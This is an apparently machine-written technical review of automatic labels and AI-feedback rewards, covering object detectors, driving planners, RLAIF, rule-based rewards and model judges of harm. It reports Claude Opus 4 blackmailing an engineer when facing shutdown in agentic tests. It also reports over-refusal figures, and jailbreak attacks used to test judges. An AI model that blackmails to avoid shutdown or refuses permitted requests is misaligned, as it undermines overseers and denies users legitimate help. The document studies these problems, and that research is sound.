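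Research on object detectors shows more clearly how labeling errors affect a trained model. During training, a detector normally treats unlabeled parts of an image as background. If a motorcyclist is left unlabeled, the detector is therefore trained to treat motorcyclists as background too. False labels train it to detect objects where there are none.

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, compared these effects in 445 training runs. They used large vision-language models to label images, trained small detectors on those labels, and tested the detectors against human labels. Each labeling model had a confidence threshold. A high threshold produces few labels, most of them correct. Lowering it finds more objects but also produces more false labels. The table shows results for 70,000 images from the BDD driving dataset. The detector score is mean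 average precision, which has a maximum of 1 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Source of labels | Confidence threshold | Labels that were right | Objects that got a label | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.2 | 47–48% | 51% | 0.280 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0.278 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.8 | 96% | less than 0.1% | 0.000 |
| YOLO-World | 0.2 | 80% | 25% | 0.271 |
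| YOLO-World | 0.5 | 91% | 11% | 0.259 |
| YOLO-World | 0.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.247 |
| People | – | – | – | 0.434 |

The detector trained on the most precise labels was the worst in every comparison of this kind, on all four datasets. The share of objects that received a label was the best single predictor of the detector's quality. This suggests that missing labels do more harm than false ones, but changing the threshold affects both at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

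The labels that best matched human ones did not train the best detectors. On a set of ordinary web images, YOLO-World's labels matched human labels most closely at a threshold of 0.5, with an F1 score of 0.785. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced the F1 score to 0.715 but raised the score of the detector trained on the labels from 0.681 to 0.715.

Griffin and colleagues estimate that automatically labeling the driving images took 20 minutes and cost 29 cents, compared with about 2,500 hours of human work. With automatic labels, the detector scored at most 0.298 on these images, compared with 0.434 with human labels, and the errors heavily affected vulnerable road users. With human labels, it scored 0.313 for riders and 0.320 for motorcycles. With the automatic labels they examined by category, it never scored above 0.044 for either, and with YOLO-World's labels it scored 0 for both at every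 threshold. Part of the problem was that some labeling models did not connect the word "rider" with any object. A clearer prompt might fix this, but someone would first have to notice that the labels were missing riders.

Another study suggests that the most harmful kind of error depends on the data. In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025), Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues trained a teacher detector on a few human-labeled images, used it to label many more, and trained a student on both sets. On KITTI, a driving dataset with relatively clean labels, the student scored 48.5 out of 100. Removing noisy labels, such as badly placed boxes, raised its score to 52.2, while removing false labels raised it only to 49.0. On BDD, removing false labels helped more than removing noisy ones.

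They had more trouble isolating the harm from missing labels. Discarding every KITTI image with a missing label lowered the score to 47.5, but it also removed more than half of the images. On BDD, every image had at least one missing label. The teacher there had human labels for only 1% of the images and overlooked 64% of the objects. Adding almost 70,000 automatically labeled images made the student slightly worse than the teacher.

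### Distance from the recorded path

A recorded drive also contains an automatic label for planning, because it shows where the car actually went. Average displacement error (ADE) measures how far a planned path is from that recording. If p(t) is the planned position at time t, g(t) is the recorded position, and there are T time steps, then

ADE = (1 / T) × Σ |p(t) − g(t)|

WOD-E2E uses four positions per second for five seconds, so T is 20. ADE needs no human ratings, but it counts any departure from the recorded path as error. If the driver passed an obstacle on the left, an equally safe path on the right gets a bad score. ADE can also give a good score to a path that clips a pedestrian, as long as it stays close to the recording.

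Waymo introduced the Rater Feedback Score, which is based on human ratings of possible driving paths. For one critical moment in a clip, a model generates up to 64 possible paths, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, including at least one good path, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can subtract more when several problems occur together.

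A planned path then earns points for being close to a path that people rated highly. The score allows a certain sideways and lengthwise distance from each rated path. At normal road speeds, the limits are 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 meters after five seconds. If m is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit, then

score = rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

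A plan within the limits gets the full rating. A plan that is 1.2 meters to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds of driving has an m of 1.2 and scores about 6.3 at that point. The calculation uses whichever rated path gives the highest score, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

This measure allows for several good ways to handle a situation, but it has its own criterion errors. One safety problem lowers the score by 2 points, the same as unnecessary braking and inefficiency together. The difference between stopping before a crosswalk and stopping on it can fall within the 4-meter limit. Because the minimum score is 4, a sensible path that nobody rated can score the same as one that drives into a wall.

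### Which measure makes a better reward

Xu and colleagues compared ADE with the Rater Feedback Score for 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard and found only a mild relation between them. They give no correlation coefficient, but some systems performed very differently on the two measures. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 meters, but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many systems but one of the highest Rater Feedback Scores.

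Two of the submitted systems used these measures as rewards in GRPO, starting from the same family of vision-language models. AutoVLA, with a reward based on ADE, reached a Rater Feedback Score of 7.56, while Poutine, with a reward based on the human ratings, reached 7.99. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved both systems but improved Poutine significantly more, which they attribute mainly to the reward.

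That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two systems trained on different additional datasets and used different prompts and written explanations. HMVLM also beat AutoVLA, scoring 7.74 without reinforcement learning. Poutine had a further advantage because its reward was the measure the leaderboard used to rank it. Its higher score shows that it learned to produce paths close to those raters liked, but such paths may not lead to fewer crashes. None of these tests checked what would happen if the car followed its planned path in traffic.

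Even so, Poutine achieved its result with a reward that required very little human data. Waymo released ratings only for the validation clips, and Bao and colleagues count 1,368 rated paths in them.

Results from 2026 suggest that ADE is more informative when the systems being compared are similar. Bao and colleagues trained eight models on WOD-E2E with and without their new labels, which identify important objects and describe how those objects should affect the car's driving.

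| Model | ADE without new labels (meters) | ADE with new labels (meters) | Rater score without | Rater score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 3.49 | 2.94 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | 3.37 | 2.97 | 7.05 | 7.66 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 16.23 | 3.02 | 5.28 | 7.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.95 | 3.04 | 5.37 | 7.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 27.88 | 3.06 | 5.21 | 7.56 |
| Impromptu-VLA-7B | 5.96 | 3.17 | 6.31 | 7.45 |
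| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.99 | 3.35 | 5.24 | 7.33 |
| AutoVLA-3B | 5.01 | 3.60 | 6.18 | 7.17 |

With the new labels, the two measures rank the eight models in almost the same order. These models learned from the same examples and produced the same kind of output, whereas the leaderboard entries differed in both. The table's scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's because they come from the 456 rated validation frames and from models that saw only three cameras.

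The rater score rose by 1.60 points on average, but much of that came from models that started out weak. The four models without previous driving training gained about 2.2 points on average, and the four driving models gained about 1.0. Bao and colleagues also trained three of the models on a version of the labels that did not mark where objects were in the image. Adding the locations raised the rater score by 0.71 points for Alpamayo-1.5, but only by 0.10 for Qwen3-VL and 0.21 for the smaller Cosmos model. People had pointed to each of those objects by hand before software traced its outline.

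## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rather than a person judges a chatbot's replies, and those judgments supply the reward. The reward has to come from a judgment of the text because a reply to a dangerous question has no record to compare it with, whereas a recorded drive at least shows where the car went.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

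Bai and colleagues began with a language model that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize its reply using one of their 16 principles and rewrite it. In the new reply, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

They did this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful.

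Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated. For example, the fourth-round critique of a reply about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught was that it might be too intense for young children, although the prompt had not mentioned children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when they revised replies without critiquing them first.

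The second stage produced the preference labels described at the start of the report. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of replies to prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, and the judge compared the replies in each pair. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The researchers combined the judge's labels with 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on both sets and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

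All the harmlessness labels in this stage were therefore automatic, and all the helpfulness labels were human. The human labels mattered for safety training too, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than recording only which reply it preferred. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, however, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme replies. The researchers got better behavior by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's choice but removed most of its confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% trains the preference model toward a gap of 4.6 points between the two replies' scores, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4.

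Crowdworkers found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had led workers to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, Bai and colleagues told workers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the model's objections. This difference favored AI feedback, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

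Too much training also made the model respond harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies.

### Human and AI labels on the same replies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They used a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, each with two possible replies and a person's choice of the safer one. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on labels for the same pairs generated by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 model.

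To get a label, they showed the judge two numbered replies and measured how likely it was to write "1" or "2" next. Because language models can favor a reply for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the judge gives reply A a 70% chance when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label for A is 60%. The reward model then trains on

loss = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

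where p is the probability, according to the reward model, that A is better. The loss is lowest when p is exactly 0.6, so the reward model learns a slight preference for A. If the label recorded only that A won, the loss would be −ln(p), which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training would then push the two scores further and further apart, even though the judge was unsure.

People judged the results, rating each reply as harmless or harmful without comparing it with another:

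| Training | Replies that people rated harmless |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64% |
| Human feedback | 76% |
| AI feedback | 88% |

The difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. People liked models trained on either kind of feedback about equally for summarizing posts and giving helpful answers.

The result is surprising because even with the best prompt, the judge agreed with the human labels on only 72% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. If the human labels were always right, training on them should have worked better. A plausible explanation is that the human labels came from many people who applied different standards, while the judge was more consistent, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

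They also didn't report how often each model refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect harmlessness rating, so some of the 12-point advantage could come from excessive caution. Still, the ratings came from people, so the judge's mistakes could not have inflated them.

### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent found a problem that comparisons between replies can hide. They used GPT-3.5 to label replies to 18,500 prompts by preference and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on those labels. Evaluators then compared the trained model with the original on 240 new prompts and separately marked whether each reply was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

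| Result | Before reinforcement learning | Basic AI feedback | HRLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rate against the original model | – | 58.1% | 56.9% |
| Satisfactory replies, all 240 prompts | 62.9% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Satisfactory replies, 20 safety prompts | 90% | 95% | 100% |

With basic AI feedback, evaluators preferred the new model's replies more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. The main cause was the AI judge, which identified the better reply in 78% of pairs on open questions, but in only 56% on math problems and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is close to chance. It tended to favor detailed, well-presented replies whether or not they were correct. The policy learned to write more detailed replies, which contained more false statements and faulty reasoning.

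Human evaluators can be right both to prefer the new model's replies more often than the old model's and to judge fewer of them satisfactory. If training improves the presentation of 30 correct replies out of 100 and introduces serious errors into five other correct ones, the new model wins 30 comparisons and loses five, but it gives five fewer satisfactory replies.

Hybrid reinforcement learning from AI feedback (HRLAIF) adds a check for correctness. For math and multiple-choice questions, the judge first compares each final answer with an answer key. It ranks every correct reply above every wrong one, then compares the reasoning only among the correct replies. This raised the judge's accuracy to at least 80% on both kinds of question. The method also used GPT-4 to find harmful replies from the original model, had the original model rewrite them, and trained on about 1,000 pairs of original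 and rewritten replies.

Basic AI feedback reduced the overall quality of replies but not their harmlessness. Satisfactory replies to the safety prompts rose from 18 to 19 out of 20, a change too small to show an improvement. A developer who tested only harmlessness would have missed the drop in quality on other prompts. With longer training, the overall share of satisfactory replies fell further, to 54.6%.

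### From broad principles to single questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the definition of harm to the AI judge. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted much more control over OpenAI's models, so they replaced the broad question with simple yes-or-no questions for a model to answer, such as whether a reply contains an apology, refuses the request, criticizes the user, or provides what the user asked for.

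Rules then rank the possible combinations for each type of request. If a user asks for malware, the best reply is a short apology and a refusal. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and a reply with working malware ranks last. If a user asks the model to classify a hateful message, the rules favor helping, because labeling such a message doesn't spread it.

During reinforcement learning, a model judge estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The reward is

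total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number based on these probabilities, and each w is the weight on its φ. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The researchers fit the weights on machine-written replies whose correct order they knew from the rules, aiming for each better reply to have a total score at least one point higher than each worse one. If the helpfulness score is 2.0 for malware and 0.5 for a polite refusal, the added terms must favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points to meet that target.

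People labeled only 518 replies for this method, and the researchers used them to improve the judge's instructions. On these same replies, their largest judge answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and a medium-sized one answered 74.8%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the judges weren't tested on separate replies.

For comparison, trained annotators rated replies to several thousand safety-related prompts. Researchers on the team then evaluated the finished models without knowing which model had written which reply:

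| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model refused far fewer acceptable requests than the model trained on human safety labels, but it sometimes produced unsafe content. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1 score, and the rule-based model scored 97.1 to the other model's 91.7. The F1 score weights both kinds of failure equally, but for requests about weapons, a developer might reasonably prefer the more cautious model.

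The human labels had caused problems before this test. The first model trained on them refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Only a third of the sets of human-rated replies to such requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model hardly learned that refusing could be wrong. The team had to add examples of bad refusals by hand. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the judge scores whatever the policy writes during training, including unnecessary refusals. In another experiment, some annotators preferred replies to self-harm messages that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries.

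### Giving the policy the rules

In Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, the written rules determine the labels, but the policy learns only from those labels and from example replies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the policy the rules. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

First, a model is given the relevant policy and answers safety-related prompts, referring to the policy in its reasoning. A reward model, also given the policy, selects good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the selected examples, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. Finally, the same reward model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. No person labels the answers or the reasoning.

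In one example, a user sent an encoded message asking for a way to pay for a pornographic website that the police couldn't trace. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the message in its reasoning, applied the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, including how much they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. If the reward model misreads a rule, the same mistake can affect both the choice of training examples and the reward.

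Anthropic now uses its constitution for more than comparing pairs of replies. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to create many kinds of training data. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that these uses include ranking responses. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic says that training after the initial stage aims to produce an assistant whose behavior matches the constitution's values.

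Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) gives a reason for going beyond labels. In tests where models acted as agents and faced being shut down, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the behavior came mainly from the initial training on text and that later safety training had failed to discourage it. Most of that safety training used human feedback on ordinary chats without tool use, so human labels had also left a gap in the situations they covered.

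In one experiment, Anthropic put a model in situations similar to those in the test and trained it only on the responses in which it had behaved well, which is equivalent to giving each response a yes-or-no label and keeping the approved ones. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Explaining what made an action good seems to have helped the model more than just labeling the action as good.

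### Labels that anyone can recompute

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, point out that rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment still rely on a model to decide whether a reply satisfies a rule. Their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, cannot remove that dependence but makes it easier to inspect.

A language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fills in a form about each prompt and reply. For the prompt, it records the topic, whether the user mentions an educational, historical or fictional purpose, and whether the user wants a method or a list of steps. For the reply, it records whether it refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings, or suggests sources of help. Eight fixed rules turn the form into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

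1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The reply with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label. Anyone with the saved forms and the rules can recompute every label without running the language model again.

Lyu and Rahmani used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to confirm that no two rules can give the same reply different verdicts. They also went through all 5,120 ways to fill in the form and found 476 that no rule covers. These checks concern the rules and can't detect a form filled in incorrectly, and one wrong entry can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks, for a chemistry class, why people should never mix bleach and ammonia:

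| | Correct form | Form that wrongly records a request for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an informative answer | Helpful compliance | Harmful compliance |
| Verdict on a refusal | Unjustified refusal | Justified refusal |
| Preferred reply | The answer | The refusal |

This type of error was common. Six people answered the prompt questions for 200 prompts, and the researchers compared their most frequent answers with the model's. On 43 of the 182 prompts the researchers could compare, the model wrongly answered that the user wanted a list of steps. It never made the opposite error. The researchers did not measure how many preference labels these errors reversed.

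On eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused or encouraged the user to seek help instead of completing the form. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so the failure rate was 36% on one of the most sensitive subjects, compared with 4% overall. Encouraging someone to seek help may be a good reply in a conversation, but here it leaves the prompt without a label. None of the 356 prompts selected for training had this problem, so it did not affect the trained model. In a larger dataset, the same failure could remove many of the examples most needed for training.

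Finished models can also have good overall figures but handle conversations about suicide and self-harm less well. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported very low rates of unnecessary refusal but some regressions in these conversations. Anthropic largely corrected these by changing the instructions the model receives in its chat app. This result does not show that automatic labels caused the regressions.

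Lyu and Rahmani used 465 labeled pairs of replies to train Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, with direct preference optimization. This method makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model and isn't strictly reinforcement learning. The trained model refused 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

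Without results for Gemma from before this training, these figures can't show whether the labels improved it. They are also rough measures of safety. A program counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each reply for typical phrases, and about 70% of the replies to harmless prompts reached the length limit, so many may have been incomplete.

A second experiment compared the rule-based labels with direct judgments, which the same Llama model made by reading the prompts and replies without filling in a form. The two methods disagreed on 93 (21%) of the 443 pairs that both had labeled. Gemma refused 45.6% of the harmless prompts after training on the direct judgments and 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels. It refused about 85% of the toxic prompts in both cases. This suggests that separating the judgment into steps can reduce unnecessary refusals, but the comparison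 was not neutral because the pairs were selected with the rule-based method.

### When judge and policy share a blind spot

A judge built from the same base model as the policy may miss the same kinds of harm. For example, if neither recognizes a new slang term for a dangerous drug, the policy may give advice about the drug, the judge may rate the advice as safe, and the reward will then encourage similar answers. Having the judge check again won't help if it lacks the information needed to identify the term.

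Some evidence suggests that harmful behavior can originate in the base model. Anthropic concluded this about blackmail, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also attributes unsafe behavior to the base model. Neither result shows that a judge built on the same base model would approve the behavior, since a model can label an action as bad even if it would sometimes take that action. But Kohli's test of nine judges showed that models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

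Judges no stronger than the policy have still improved it, which is the best reply to this objection. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to label summaries and trained a policy of the same size. The judge's labels matched people's preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, but people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. With a judge much larger than the policy, the figure was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

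In another test, the same model served as both the judge and the starting policy. The judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the scores directly as the reward. People preferred the trained model's helpful answers to the original's 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognize a better answer more reliably than it can write one. Its judgments can be useful even when many are wrong, as long as the errors don't consistently favor the same kind of reply.

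These results show that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy, but they don't settle whether shared blind spots are a problem. Both tests measured summaries or helpful answers, while Lee and colleagues' harmlessness result came from a judge much larger than the policy. Both tests also measured average quality. If the judge and policy both miss a kind of harm that appears in 1% of conversations, an evaluation of 500 random conversations will include only about five examples. The average can improve considerably while the policy's replies in those five get worse.

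Using a different model as judge is not enough either. Tencent's judge came from another company, but training with it still produced a policy that favored detail over correctness. An answer key helped because it contained information the judge had not been using reliably. For harmful speech, such information usually has to come from people. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that using the same yes-or-no questions in training and evaluation can produce correlated errors, and they added human evaluations partly for that reason.

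People judged the finished models in all four of the main studies described here: Constitutional AI, Lee and colleagues' comparison, HRLAIF and rule-based rewards. A developer who uses AI feedback to save money may be tempted to skip this human evaluation too. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

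## Where model judges of harm differ from people

A developer could skip the final human evaluation with some confidence if model judges closely reproduced people's judgments of harm. Developers typically test a judge on a fixed set of replies that people have labeled, and many judges agree with those labels very often. In use, though, a judge may face replies that look quite different from those in the test set.

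### Judges on unfamiliar replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on the kinds of replies that safety testing produces. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, both directly and in altered forms meant to get around safety training. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. Raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

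The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, all specialized for detecting harm. The main comparison used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy listed as 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. When half the examples are harmful, J is twice the accuracy, minus one, so even the higher figure corresponds to a J of only 0.14.

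Choosing a different cutoff would not have helped much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. A policy's writing changes during training, so a judge that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate.

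These figures come from an unusually hard sample. The researchers first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to rate only the replies it flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognize. Including them can make a judge look much more accurate. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, a judge that gets all of those right and 55 of the other 100 has an overall accuracy of 95.5%, even though it is barely better than chance on the replies that need judgment. Nobody checked whether the replies StrongREJECT had not flagged were harmful.

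False rejects, here harmless replies that a judge labels harmful, add up when an attacker tries many times. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 harmless replies is 63%. Safety tests usually count an attack as successful once the judge flags any reply. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

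Combining the four judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. The nine models in Kohli's panel also shared errors.

More recent results also suggest that judges handle clear cases well but mixed ones badly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared automatic labels with one person's classification of 105 replies from three frontier models. The labels matched 35 of the 38 replies that the person classed as compliance, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 requests for clarification, but only 5 of the 27 classed as "safe help", a category separate from both compliance and refusal. Labels from different versions of the judging prompt agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's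 kappa of 0.75, so checking their consistency would have done little to reveal this gap. However, the comparison used only one human rater, and another might have classed different replies as safe help.

### Different definitions of harm

Some of these disagreements aren't mistakes, because judges and people may be assessing different things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, while a person may decide that the joke couldn't plausibly hurt anyone.

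Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none. (Some papers fit more than one description.) In many of these papers, researchers reported how often a model behaved harmfully without having decided what counted as harmful.

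The team measured the effect by applying eight evaluators from these papers to the same 2,080 replies, which came from two attacks on two Llama models. One attack altered the prompt, and the other changed the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. The first author labeled the 1,040 replies from the prompt attack by hand, using written guidelines, and found 48 harmful (4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's). The eight evaluators' figures for the same replies ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

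The team published detailed counts for four of the evaluators, from which J follows directly:

| Evaluator | Harmful replies approved, out of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, out of 992 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.23 |

Llama Guard 3 looks far better here than it and three other judges did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of replies. All eight evaluators approved 918 of these 1,040 replies and flagged another 10, so they disagreed on only 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered harmful.

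The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama-2's replies and 1.9% of Llama-3's, while OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% of Llama-2's and 7.7% of Llama-3's. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

Wan and colleagues do not report how much of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm and how much from mistakes, but their counts allow a rough estimate for OpenAI Moderation. It differed from the annotator on 80 replies. In 23 cases (29%), the definitions differed, because it approved a harmful reply to a request for misinformation, a category it doesn't cover. At least 32 cases (40%) were mistakes. It flagged replies that another program recognized as refusals, usually of requests about bombs or other weapons, because it scored each reply without the request. The remaining 25 cases have no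 stated explanation.

The HarmBench classifier's disagreements with the annotator may be due more to different definitions of harm. Of the 27 disagreements, 14 were over Llama-3 replies to requests for things like fake news and fake reviews. The classifier's test is whether a reply is an unambiguous example of what the user requested, so a half-hearted fake story may not qualify.

Researchers can also change the result after the judging by choosing a different cutoff for harm. One model judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

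The human labels depended on a definition too. For weapons and hacking, the annotator counted a reply as harmful if it gave steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm. A model judge whose prompt spelled out criteria for harm agreed most closely with these labels (kappa 0.81). If the annotator had followed different guidelines, another evaluator might have agreed most closely.

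### How far experts agree

A single annotator can't show whether other people would give the same labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to made-up messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes with a detailed rubric, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

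The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that the raters gave each reply the same score, so all the variation in scores comes from differences between replies. An ICC near 0 means that a score depends almost entirely on who gave it and on chance. Researchers commonly call agreement poor when the ICC is below 0.40.

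| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

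The lowest figure, 0.087, is for how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist scored 163 as 2. Interviews showed that this psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

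The low ICC figures for harm are harder to interpret. When most replies deserve nearly the same score, even small differences between raters make up much of the variation, which lowers ICC. This may have happened here, since one rater's average scores on the two harm factors were above 4.7 out of 5. The paper also describes the harm scale in two conflicting ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm.

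Models and people disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Model scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the raters' average by 0.60 points, about the same as for hallucinations. The difference was 0.57 points for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but fairly small.

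Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because their clinical philosophies differed, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. One looked first for direct harm. Another worried that a cold reply, however safe, would make someone close the chat and not seek help again. The third emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The interviews support this account, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is.

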